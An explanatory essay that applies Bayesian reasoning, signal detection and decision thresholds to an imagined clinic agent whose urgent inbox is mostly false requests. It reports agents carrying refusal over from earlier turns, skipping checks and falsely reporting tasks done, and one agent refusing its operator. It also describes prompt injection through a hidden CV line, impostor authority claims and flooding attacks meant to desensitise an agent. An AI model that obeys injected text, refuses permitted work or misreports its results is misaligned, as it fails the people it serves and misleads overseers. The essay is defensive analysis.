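# How an AI agent should update its trust in requests after many false ones

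## The problem of a channel in which most requests are false

A false alarm is a report of an emergency when there is none. Between 94% and 98% of burglar-alarm activations in the United States are false, and the police still have to decide whether to send a car to the next one. AI agents now face similar decisions. An agent is an AI system that reads messages and takes actions with tools, with little step-by-step human direction. A channel is any route by which requests reach it, such as an inbox, a chat, a form or an alert queue. The problem is how far a long run of false requests should lower the agent's trust in the next one, and how the agent should then respond.

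An imaginary clinic puts an agent in charge of its urgent inbox. The inbox gets 1,000 messages a month, and 5 of them are genuine. The other 995 come from a faulty monitoring device, pranksters, and people who want the clinic to do something it should not. The agent can page a nurse, call an ambulance, and unlock the drug store. One morning, an unknown sender writes that a patient has collapsed in the car park and asks the agent to unlock the drug store.

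### Two errors and a base rate

The share of genuine requests in a channel is its base rate, which for the clinic is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. The agent can make two errors. It can act on a fake, which is a false alarm (a term people also use for the fake itself), or fail to act on a genuine emergency, which is a miss. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, also covers the two ways of being right, which *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) calls correct detections and correct rejections. With so low a base rate, the share of correct answers is a useless measure, because an agent that closed every message unread would be right 99.5% of the time and still miss every genuine emergency.

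Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and in real inboxes the increase can be large. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three physicians label 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The physicians found a medical hazard in 8.2% of them. The researchers then tested rule-based filters, trained classifiers and large language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on the same messages. One screen caught 85.5% of the hazards, but it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages and still missed 12 hazards per 1,000. Those figures imply that a little under 10% of the flagged messages held a hazard, barely more than in the inbox as a whole. No tool or combination of tools both caught 80% of hazards and passed 80% of harmless messages, which was the bar for sorting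 without clinicians. These patients were not lying, whereas some of the imaginary clinic's senders are trying to deceive it, and its base rate is about sixteen times lower.

Even when few requests are genuine, the evidence in a particular message can make it much more believable. Bayes' rule starts with the probability that a request is genuine before its own evidence is considered (the prior). It then adjusts that probability by how much more often such evidence comes with genuine requests than with false ones, which gives the posterior. Suppose 4 of the 5 genuine messages name a patient who has an appointment that day, and 20 of the 995 fakes do too, by luck or by research. Then 4 of the 24 messages with a matching name are genuine, so a match raises the probability from 0.5% to about 17%. Without a match, the probability falls to about 0.1%, because only 1 of the remaining 976 messages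 is genuine. A message at 17% is still probably fake, but that probability may be far too high to ignore if someone could be dying. The decision to ignore a message therefore depends on the possible harm as well as on how likely the message is to be genuine.

Past fakes affect this calculation through the prior, because the agent uses them to estimate the base rate. Once it knows the rate, it learns almost nothing from one more fake. If 5 in 1,000 messages are genuine, a given run of 200 messages has better than a one-in-three chance of being all fake even if nothing about the inbox has changed. An agent that knew the rate all along and still trusts message 201 less than message 1 is counting the same evidence twice. The run is informative if the agent didn't know the rate at the start, or if the rate may be changing.

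### Claims and instructions

The car-park message contains a claim, "A patient has collapsed", and an instruction, "Unlock the drug store". The record of fakes affects how likely the claim is to be true, but authority to give the instruction depends on who the sender is. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow, such as the clinic's manager or the duty doctor. A stranger who has found a collapsed patient is still not a principal, so if the claim turns out to be true, the agent should send a nurse and call an ambulance but leave the drug store locked. The duty doctor may be mistaken about what a patient needs and still have the authority to order the store opened.

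AI developers now write this distinction into the guidance for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to from those whose interests it should give weight to. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions inside an email, a document or a tool result as information, and decide what to do with it under the guidance of its principals. Claude should also still care about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals, so it can help them without obeying them. OpenAI trains its models to give priority to the system's instructions, then the developer's, then the user's, and last those in tool output. A message that the clinic's agent fetches from its inbox with a tool would rank last, however urgent it was.

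A sender's authority can depend on whether a claim is true. "I am the duty doctor" is such a claim, and a history of impostors is a good reason to doubt it. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, but less wary when a supposed authority asks for more caution. The same approach suits the clinic. The agent can keep the store locked at an unverified doctor's request with little risk, but before opening it for the same sender, the agent needs an out-of-band check, which is confirmation by a route the sender does not control, such as a call to the doctor's usual number.

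Language models are bad at telling claims from instructions. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. Databases can be built to keep data and commands separate, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability. He therefore advises limiting what the system can do, for example by giving a model that reads someone's text only that person's privileges. By this rule,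 an agent that reads strangers' mail should not hold the key to the drug store.

The rule also means that an agent can more safely take claims seriously, because it has fewer dangerous powers. In an experiment in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), artificial agents received an identical false report under different declared levels of trust in its source. In each run with a trusting agent, the falsehood led to roughly nine hundred futile acts over a week, while a distrusting agent made none. But the surrounding system had separate authority over what counted as fact. It refused all 5,455 attempts and so kept the falsehood out of its accepted record. The experimenters set the trust levels, so the result is evidence about how trust affects an agent's actions, but not about how false reports should change that trust.

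### Four things that can change

After a month of fakes, "the agent trusts the inbox less" could describe any of several changes, and they call for different reasons.

- Its belief, meaning the probability it gives to the next claim. Fakes properly lower this until it matches the base rate.
- Its action threshold, the probability above which acting costs less, on average, than ignoring. This depends on the cost of a wasted trip and the cost of a missed patient. More fakes leave both where they were, unless each response ties up something scarce, such as the only nurse on duty.
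- How much it checks. Between ignoring a message and acting on it there is usually something cheaper to do, like looking at the appointment list or ringing reception. Fakes pull both ways here: the sender's word is worth less, so a check is more needed, but most checks will find nothing.
- Whom it suspects. Forty fakes from one address are strong evidence about that address, weaker evidence about the inbox, and next to none about the clinic's manager writing through a separate account. Suspicion can spread to everyone all the same, and at least one deployed agent has refused its own operator.

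The agent's belief that a message is genuine and its threshold for acting on it are the easiest to confuse. Lynn and colleagues treat probabilities and payoffs separately in their model of decisions, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes how an observer can move the criterion for saying "yes" to suit the payoffs, independently of how well the observer can tell signal from noise. An outsider sees only the response. When the agent closes a genuine message, it may have put the probability that the message was genuine near zero, or it may have put it at 10% and required 20%. Better evidence would help with the near-zero estimate, but if the threshold was too high, someone has to correct the payoffs used to set it.

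In people, much of this is called alarm fatigue, a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. The cry-wolf effect is the part caused by disbelief, but overload can also stop people from responding to alarms they believe. Before a fatal train collision in Washington, DC, in 2009, the control system was producing about 8,000 alerts a week about faulty track circuits, and federal investigators concluded that the volume would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers. Even a dispatcher who believed every alert could have had too many to get to the one that mattered.

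### Where the false requests come from

The clinic's faulty device is the simplest source. Its rate of false alarms doesn't depend on how the clinic responds, so its past record is a fair guide to its next alarm, and the lasting fix is to repair it. People who send hoaxes for amusement want a reaction, so they may send more if an ambulance appears in the car park and fewer if the reply is dull.

Flooding means sending many false requests to exhaust, mislead or desensitise whoever sorts them. The sender wants the receiver to lose trust. Someone who wants the clinic to ignore a real alarm on Friday can send fakes from Monday to Thursday. Someone who wants the drug store opened can send so many requests that the agent starts to skip its checks. An agent that lowers its trust as the number of fakes rises therefore helps the flooder, though the same response is sensible when a broken sensor is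 the cause. Public services such as emergency phone lines get a mixture of all these kinds of false report, and an agent can't tell from the count of 995 how many there are of each.

### What earlier messages do to a language model

A fixed spam filter handles message 301 the same way it handled message 1. But an agent built on a language model reads each message along with everything else in its context (the text the model works from at one time), which can include the previous 300 messages and its own replies to them. Many agents also save notes and read them in later sessions. So earlier fakes can affect how the agent reads a new message for reasons that have nothing to do with Bayes' rule. The experiments that follow did not use false emergencies, so they apply to the clinic only by analogy.

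Repeated refusals may themselves make an agent more likely to refuse the next request. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three open models' behaviour carried over from one turn to the next in a series of similar questions. Refusal carried over most. After refusing, the models refused again about 90% of the time; after answering, they answered again about 70% of the time. Those rates add up to roughly 1.6, where 1 would mean that the last turn made no difference. Some of this must come from the similarity between neighbouring questions. In a test on one model that held the question fixed and varied only what came before it, the sums were 1.17 and 1.05 on the two sets of refusal questions. The effect of history itself therefore looks real but much smaller than the first sum suggests. It also weakened when the topics were shuffled, but an inbox where every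 message is about an emergency lacks that variety.

Agents also stop checking once they have experience with a task. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task such as scheduling a meeting, silently changed one detail of the calendar, task-list or mail service they were using, and then gave them a similar task. Agents new to the task looked up the documentation in 70% to 100% of the runs where they needed it, while agents that had done one earlier task did so in at most 6%. Where the documentation was incomplete, the success rate was 63% for new agents and 23% for agents with outdated experience, and most of the failed runs ended with the agent reporting the task done. An agent that has closed 300 fake requests without calling reception has a much longer history of not checking to copy.

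A note saved after one chance failure can bias an agent's later sessions. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), eleven models each wrote a lesson from a run in which the more reliable of two tools failed by chance. When a fresh session of the same model had this lesson in memory, it chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of runs, even though it was given the full reliability log. With an irrelevant note in memory instead, it did so in 0.4%. The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but small or absent in the Claude and GPT models. It was about four times weaker when the log stated that failures were independent. At the clinic, a note reading "collapse reports are hoaxes", written by the agent after one bad afternoon, could bias later sessions in the same way.

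Merely reading text can shift a model's views too. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated positions on moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate, and a 27.2% shift in Grok 4's political positions after it had only read about the topics. Models may hold such opinions more loosely than a belief that a nurse can go and check, such as whether someone is lying on the ground in a car park.

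Wiping the context every morning would remove some of these habits, but it would also remove what the agent had learned. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, experience that was still valid raised success from 63% to 100%. In a fresh session, the clinic's agent would not know that 995 of its 1,000 messages are fake unless the clinic told it. The clinic could give that rate in one sentence, and the agent would not have to read the 995 fake messages to learn it.

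## Probability and costs: when to ignore, check or act

Once the clinic has told its agent that 5 messages in 1,000 are genuine, the agent must combine that rate with each message's contents, then decide whether to ignore the message, check it or act on it. Both steps need only short arithmetic, though the inputs can be hard to get right.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds that a message is genuine are the probability that it is genuine divided by the probability that it is fake. For the clinic they are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. Let G stand for "genuine", F for "fake" and E for the evidence in the message. Bayes' rule then gives:

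P(G given E) = P(G) × P(E given G) ÷ P(E)

P(F given E) = P(F) × P(E given F) ÷ P(E)

P(E) is how often such evidence turns up at all. It is the same in both lines, so dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels it and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(E given G) ÷ P(E given F), or how many times more likely the evidence is with a genuine request than with a false one. Suppose the car-park message mentions that the entrance barrier is stuck, and such local detail is 20 times more common in genuine messages than in false ones. The odds that the message is genuine rise from 1:199 to 20:199, a probability of 20/219, or about 9%. The agent would need a likelihood ratio of 199 to reach even odds.

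A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged (University of Dundee, *5.6 Updating odds*), and many features that make a message feel convincing have a ratio close to 1. Suppose the word "urgent" appears in all 5 genuine messages and in 900 of the 995 fakes. The ratio is about 1.1, so the word raises the probability that a message is genuine from 0.5% to 0.55%. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, treats the frequency of the cue as a second base rate that is easy to neglect. A learner has to allow for how common both the cue and the outcome are, or it will overrate any cue that appears often.

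Doctors make a related mistake with medical tests. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet doctors often put the figure at 80%. Counting people can help. Of 1,000 women screened, 8 with cancer test positive, and so do 99 without it.

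An agent can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent both among genuine messages and among fakes. Two independent details with a ratio of 20 each would raise the odds that the clinic's message is genuine to 400 to 199, a probability of 67%. But a hoaxer who has visited the car park could supply both details as easily as one, so the second detail multiplies the odds by less than 20.

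### Learning the base rate from counts

An agent that doesn't know what share of messages are genuine can estimate it from past messages that it has learned were genuine or fake. The usual method keeps a count of each kind and starts both counts at 1. The estimate is the genuine count divided by the sum of the two counts, so after s genuine messages out of n, it is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), a formula that Laplace introduced in the 18th century. The two counts define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible rate is. Starting both counts at 1 makes the curve flat at first, so that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible.

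From this flat start, the first fake lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%. After 100 fakes in a row it is 1 in 102, or 0.98%, and the next fake lowers it only to 0.97%. It never reaches zero, which matters because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. An agent that used the raw proportion, 0 out of 100, could never again believe a message, even one with a live video of the patient.

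A flat start is a strange choice for an inbox that anyone can write to, since it treats a 90% rate of genuine messages as being as plausible as a 1% rate. The clinic could instead start from last month's counts of 5 genuine messages and 995 fakes. Another 100 fakes would then lower the estimate only from 0.50% to 0.45%, and a single genuine message among those 100 would put it at 0.55%. Larger counts mean that the agent already has more evidence, so each new message should change the estimate less. One genuine message out of 2 gives the same estimate as 100 out of 200, but the next few messages should change the estimate much more when the record has only 2.

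Several things can spoil the count:

- **Repeated messages from one source.** The method assumes that, for a given rate, each message is a separate draw. If one faulty monitor sent all 100 fakes, then for a new sender it would be closer to the truth to count one bad source than 100 bad messages, which from a flat start gives an estimate of 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 102.
- **A changing rate.** Someone repairs the monitor, or a prank catches on at the local school, and last year's messages become a poor guide to this week's.
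- **Messages that nobody followed up.** If the agent closes a message and records it as fake, its estimate falls whether or not the message was fake. It then closes the next one more readily. An agent could in this way bring its estimate close to zero in an inbox where a tenth of the messages were genuine.

The agent should leave messages out of its count if nobody found out whether they were true, and it should check some messages at random so that the count doesn't depend on which ones looked suspicious. The agent will learn slowly from random checks when emergencies are rare. If the clinic checked one message in 20, it would check 50 a month and find a genuine one about every four months. It would probably learn more from ambulance records and complaints, which can reveal emergencies the agent missed.

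When a rate changes over time, the usual remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Storj Labs (2022), which runs a storage network on other people's computers, rates those computers with beta counts. Its code multiplies both old counts by a "forgetting factor" before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.99, a result loses half its weight after about 69 more results, and the total weight levels off at 100.

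Used carelessly in the clinic's inbox, this method would push the estimate far too low, because the factor also shrinks the 1 that the genuine count started with. After 1,000 fakes in a row, the estimate would be below 1 in 2 million, whereas plain counting would give 1 in 1,002. If the agent discounts only what it has observed and leaves the starting counts alone, the estimate cannot fall below 1 in 102, but that minimum is twice the clinic's true rate. A memory of 100 messages contains, on average, half a genuine one, so the estimate depends mostly on the starting counts. A factor of 0.999 gives a memory of about 1,000 messages, which should contain about 5 genuine ones, but the agent would then take weeks to notice a change. Rarer emergencies therefore require a longer memory, which makes the agent slower to adapt.

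### One rate for the inbox or one for each sender

A single rate of genuine messages for the whole inbox is wrong for almost every sender. Suppose the faulty monitor sends 600 of the 995 fakes. The other senders then account for 400 messages, 5 of them genuine, so their rate is 1.25%. The inbox-wide rate of 0.5% is less than half that, and it is far too high for the monitor, which sends no genuine messages.

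The alternative is to keep separate counts for each sender. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this kind of rating for online commerce, where it combines the feedback that a trader receives. But if the agent starts from a uniform prior, it gives an address it has never seen a 50% chance of being genuine, so a hoaxer with 40 fakes on record can get back to 50% by opening a new account.

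A better method starts each new sender at the rate for the inbox, or at the rate among first messages from new senders if the clinic has recorded it. The agent must also decide how many messages this starting rate counts as. If it counts as 10 messages, the starting counts are 0.05 genuine and 9.95 fake, and one confirmed genuine message raises the estimated chance that the sender's next message is genuine from 0.5% to about 10%. If it counts as only one message, the same confirmation raises the estimate to about 50%. The right number depends on how consistent each sender is. If nearly all senders send either only genuine messages or only fakes, the number should be low, because one confirmed result is strong evidence about the sender's next message.

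All of this assumes the agent can tell who sent a message. If anyone can put the manager's name in the "from" line, an impostor can benefit from the manager's good record.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a message is genuine, after the agent has weighed everything in it. Suppose that a needless response costs 200, a missed emergency costs 100,000, and a response to a genuine call counts as free. These are made-up figures in an arbitrary unit. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × 200 and ignoring costs p × 100,000. The two are equal when:

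p = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 200 ÷ 100,200

The clinic's action threshold is therefore about 0.2%, or 1 in 501. Medicine has used the same rule since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Setting B to 100,000 and H to 200 again gives 1 in 501.

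The clinic's base rate of 0.5% is above this threshold. If the agent had no way to check messages, it should send someone every time, even though 199 out of 200 trips would be wasted. Over a month, the wasted trips would cost 199,000, compared with 500,000 for missing all five emergencies. Most managers would hate this policy, and doctors seem to dislike the medical version too. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, clinicians have not used the model widely because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they apply.

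One explanation is that people don't decide by expected costs. But Djulbegovic and colleagues note that people can also misapply the model by counting the same bad outcome in both the probability and the cost. The clinic could easily do this. If "genuine" means that someone has collapsed, the cost of a miss must be the average over all collapses, including those where the patient would have recovered anyway. If the clinic instead uses the cost of a death, p must be the probability of a death that a response would prevent. Combining the probability of a collapse with the cost of a death overstates the case for acting. B is the difference that treatment makes, so if the ambulance saves only half of the patients it reaches, B halves and the threshold roughly doubles, to 0.4%.

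It is just as easy to underestimate the cost of a false alarm. While the only nurse on duty is out in the car park, nobody is available for the next call. With 5 emergencies in a 720-hour month, an hour's absence has about a 0.7% chance of coinciding with one. If that emergency would go unanswered, the absence adds nearly 700 to the cost of each needless response. This raises the threshold to about 0.9%, which is above the clinic's base rate, so sending the nurse to every message would no longer make sense.

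### What a check is worth

An easy check changes the decision a great deal. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

Suppose the clinic's agent can ring reception and ask someone to look out of the window. The call costs 5 and confirms 95% of genuine messages and 1% of fakes. The agent responds to confirmed messages and closes the rest. The average cost of checking is therefore the cost of the call plus the average cost of closing genuine messages that fail the check and responding to fakes that pass it.

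cost of checking = 5 + p × 5% × 100,000 + (1 − p) × 1% × 200

Now suppose fakes rise about tenfold, so that 10,000 messages arrive in a month and still only 5 are genuine. Ignoring a message costs 50 on average, acting on it costs 200, and checking it costs 9.5.

| Probability that the message is genuine | Ignore | Act | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (stuck-barrier message) | 9,000 | 182 | 457 | Act |
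| 0.5% (5 in 1,000) | 500 | 199 | 32 | Check |
| 0.05% (5 in 10,000) | 50 | 200 | 9.5 | Check |
| 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 5 | 200 | 7.25 | Ignore |

Setting the costs equal gives the two thresholds. Ignoring costs less than checking only when p is below about 1 in 13,600, and acting at once costs less than checking when p is above about 3.7%. Between these limits the agent should check. The range is wide because calling reception costs very little compared with ignoring a true message or acting on a false one. If the agent couldn't check, it would be right to ignore a message with a 0.05% probability of being true, because the threshold for acting would be 0.2%. When it can check, ignoring the same message costs about five times as much as calling reception. The agent can therefore be right to lower its trust a great deal and still have no reason to ignore messages.

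A check is useful only if its result can change what the agent does. The National Academies describe a heart patient for whom an abnormal exercise test would put the probability of disease at 98% and a normal one at 76%. If the doctor would treat at either figure, the test is pointless. When 5 in 10,000 messages are genuine, the clinic's check can change the agent's decision. A confirmed message has about a 4.5% chance of being genuine, well above the action threshold, and an unconfirmed one has about 1 chance in 40,000, well below it. The agent should respond to confirmed messages even though more than 95% of them are fake. If the starting probability is 3.7%, even an unconfirmed message has almost a 0.2% chance of being genuine, which is still above the threshold, so there is little point in waiting for the result.

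The same calculation shows how costly a check can be and still be worthwhile. At a probability of 5 in 10,000, the best choice without a check is to ignore the request, which has an expected cost of 50. If calling reception cost nothing, checking would reduce this to 4.5. The call is therefore worth making if it costs less than about 45, nine times its cost here. That cost includes delay, and for a patient in cardiac arrest a slow check could cost more than a wasted trip.

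### When checks run out

Reception can't take the 10,000 calls a month needed to check every message. Suppose it can take 1,000. If the agent checks 1,000 randomly chosen messages and ignores the rest, the cost is about 460,000 a month, compared with 95,000 if it could check them all.

The agent does much better if it ranks the messages first. Suppose, as before, that 4 of the 5 genuine messages name a patient who has an appointment that day, and so do about 2% of the fakes. About 205 messages then have a matching name, and 4 of those are genuine. The agent checks all of them and uses its other 795 calls on messages without a match, where the chance of a genuine one is about 1 in 9,800. The month now costs about 119,000. A match is weak evidence, since 98% of the matching messages are still fake, but using it recovers most of the added cost of the limit on calls. Picking the last 795 at random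 also gives the agent some of the unbiased sample it needs to keep its base rate accurate.

When the agent's calls are limited, each check uses a call that could have gone to another message. The probability at which a message is worth checking then depends on what else is in the queue, rather than staying fixed at 1 in 13,600. More fakes therefore rightly make the agent less responsive, both because it believes each message less and because it has fewer calls per message.

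### How much evidence to ask for

Signal detection theory puts the same decision in terms of evidence. It asks how strong the evidence must be before the observer should say "yes", and the optimal criterion follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. The agent should act when the posterior odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives:

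act if likelihood ratio > (odds that the message is fake) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With 5 genuine messages in 1,000, the criterion is 199 × 0.002, or about 0.4, so the agent should act unless the evidence counts against the message. With 5 in 10,000, it is 1,999 × 0.002, or about 4. The action threshold is still 0.2%, but the agent needs ten times as much evidence to reach it because the base rate, which Shavit calls the prior's share of the criterion, has fallen. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an agent "raised its threshold" after a run of fakes and both be right, if one means the probability at which it acts and the other means the evidence it asks for.

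An agent with a higher criterion misses more emergencies, even if it reasons without error. Suppose the agent gives each message a score, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for fakes and 2 for genuine messages. If the agent cannot check and uses the best criterion, it catches 93% of emergencies and responds to 29% of fakes when 5 messages in 1,000 are genuine. When 5 in 10,000 are genuine, it catches only 62% of emergencies and responds to under 5% of fakes, although its ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed. A fall in the share of emergencies caught therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent has become unreasonably cynical. To catch more of them without wasting more trips, the clinic would have to give the agent better evidence, for instance by paying for the call to reception.

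### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detectors

This problem arose in computer security long before it arose for AI agents. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and has two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in about 10 records, so Axelsson grouped the records in tens, which gives 100,000 events a day, 2 of them intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, has to deal with the alarms.

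If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless event in 100,000, the officer sees about one false alarm a day and two real ones, so 66% of the alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of the alarms are still true. But if it raises a false alarm on 1 harmless event in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are true. An alarm's usefulness therefore depends far more on the detector's false-alarm rate than on how many intrusions it catches. Axelsson compared published test results with the target of 1 in 100,000 and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few that look for known attack patterns came close.

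Axelsson's conclusion that "no one will care less when the alarm goes off" if it has only a 2% chance of being true depends on a claim about people, that they have limited time and lose faith in a device that is usually wrong. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had tested this claim in computer security and relied on research into power stations, paper mills and ships. The arithmetic alone doesn't justify ignoring the alarms. If an intrusion costs 500 times as much as a needless investigation, the action threshold is 0.2%, a tenth of the alarm's chance of being true, so the officer should investigate all 102 alarms.

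An AI agent might work through 102 alarms a day without trouble, in which case the argument would be much weaker. Only experiments can show whether the agent would still treat the last alarm as carefully as the first.

Acting on every intrusion signal is wasteful because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses this problem with a waiting-time policy, which sets how long to wait before responding to a signal. Waiting works as a kind of check, since more evidence may arrive in the meantime. It suits a suspicious user account better than a collapsed patient, who may need help immediately.

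### Pascal's mugging

The action threshold falls as the cost of a miss rises, so a sender can lower it as far as they like by claiming a larger cost. Suppose one claims that ten million people will die unless the agent sends a nurse to a certain address. If each life is valued at 100,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 5 billion. The agent would need extraordinary confidence that the claim is false to put its probability below that, and even then the sender could write again and claim more deaths.

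Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill more people than ordinary digits could write out. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that gives simpler hypotheses higher probability. Because a very short description can specify an enormous number, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the threat, but a system that only multiplied probabilities by stakes might let such threats override everything else.

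In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun promises Pascal a reward in return for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one Pascal would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

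Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives a better answer by letting his belief fall as the promise grows. He gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres, but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000. Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Pascal's Muggle* develops a version of this idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the prior probability of being in that position should shrink in proportion to the number. In the clinic example, a claim about ten million deaths would then be ten million times less likely to be true than a claim about one collapse. The expected loss from ignoring either message would be 500, so the sender would need better evidence, rather than a bigger number, to strengthen the case for acting.

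Yudkowsky also gives the main objection, which is that no evidence can overcome a small enough prior. Even if the stranger tears open the sky to prove his powers, the listener still has to refuse to believe that so many lives are at stake. The difficulty mostly disappears for numbers that could arise in the known universe, because ordinary observation supplies enough evidence to overcome even a prior of 1 in 10^68. Yudkowsky found the result unsatisfying but saw no better candidate. The objection matters little in a clinic, where no plausible claim involves such numbers and a real disaster would soon be on the news.

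Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, questions whether anyone can estimate such tiny probabilities. If Pascal's estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the overestimates add far more to his expected gain than the underestimates take away, so he should plan in advance to discount his estimates. In one of Russell's examples, Pascal should divide an estimate of 1 in a trillion by 225, which is enough to make him refuse an offer that seems to return a hundredfold. But the discount is always finite, so he should still accept a thousandfold return. Oddly, he should also adjust surprisingly low estimates upwards, so he would refuse the muggers who seem most honest and pay those who seem least honest.

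*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) argues instead that Pascal can discount the mugger's offer if there are many equally large and equally unlikely rewards for keeping his wallet, even though nobody has mentioned them. The clinic's agent could reason the same way about a demand to unlock the drug store, since opening it has a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe and a minute chance of arming the person who causes one. The argument depends on whether the two sides balance. Bostrom's mugger insists that his word must count at least a little in his favour, and with stakes this large a slight imbalance would decide the matter. For the drug store, though, the imbalance probably favours refusing, since someone who wants drugs has an obvious reason to invent a catastrophe.

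An agent could also commit itself to refusing all such demands, so that nobody gains by making them. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* accepts this as an answer to threats but not to Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a trade that would benefit both sides. A report of a collapsed patient is neither a threat nor a trade, and an agent that ignored all such reports would miss every real emergency.

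The simplest protection for a working agent is to take the cost of a miss from its operator, not from the message. Bostrom's argument depends on Pascal having a utility function with no upper limit. If the clinic decides that the worst thing its agent could realistically prevent is ten deaths, the cost of a miss can't exceed 1,000,000 and the threshold can't fall below about 1 in 5,000, whatever a sender writes. This cap would be too low in a real catastrophe larger than the clinic had planned for, so the agent should still pass such a claim to a person if that takes little effort. Even when a claim clears the threshold, the agent can call the police without obeying the sender.

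An agent shouldn't use these protections to dismiss every high-stakes warning. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky regrets coining the term "Pascal's mugging" because people had begun to apply it to any appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability was low. Only 5 in 1,000 of the clinic's messages are genuine, but that is an ordinary frequency that anyone can count, and at that rate a patient collapses about once every six days.

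## Senders who adapt: game theory and the flooding of filters

So far we have treated the clinic's 995 fakes as fixed. But a sender who watches how the agent responds can change that number, and can also change what the fakes look like once the agent learns to recognise them. The number of patients who collapse stays at 5 a month, so the sender can lower the base rate of real requests by sending more fakes.

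### How many fakes it takes

A needless response costs the clinic 200 and a missed emergency costs 100,000, so its action threshold is a 1 in 501 chance that a message is genuine. If the agent can't check messages, it should stop responding once there are more than 500 fakes for each genuine message. With 5 genuine messages a month, that limit is 2,500 fakes. The inbox already gets 995, so an attacker can reach the limit by adding 1,505 a month, or about 50 a day.

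The agent is much harder to silence when it can check a message by ringing reception at a cost of only 5. Ignoring a message is then better than checking it only if the probability that it is genuine is below about 1 in 13,600, so the attacker would have to raise the total number of fakes to roughly 68,000. This holds only while reception can take every call. If reception can take 1,000 calls a month, 2,500 fakes are enough to leave about three of the five genuine messages unchecked, unless the agent can rank the messages.

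An agent that stops responding when there are 500 fakes per genuine message is reasoning correctly, because each message is so unlikely to be genuine. But by then the flood has already made the inbox worthless, since responding to 2,500 fakes costs the clinic 500,000, as much as missing all five emergencies. Further fakes can't make matters worse, provided that ignoring them is free.

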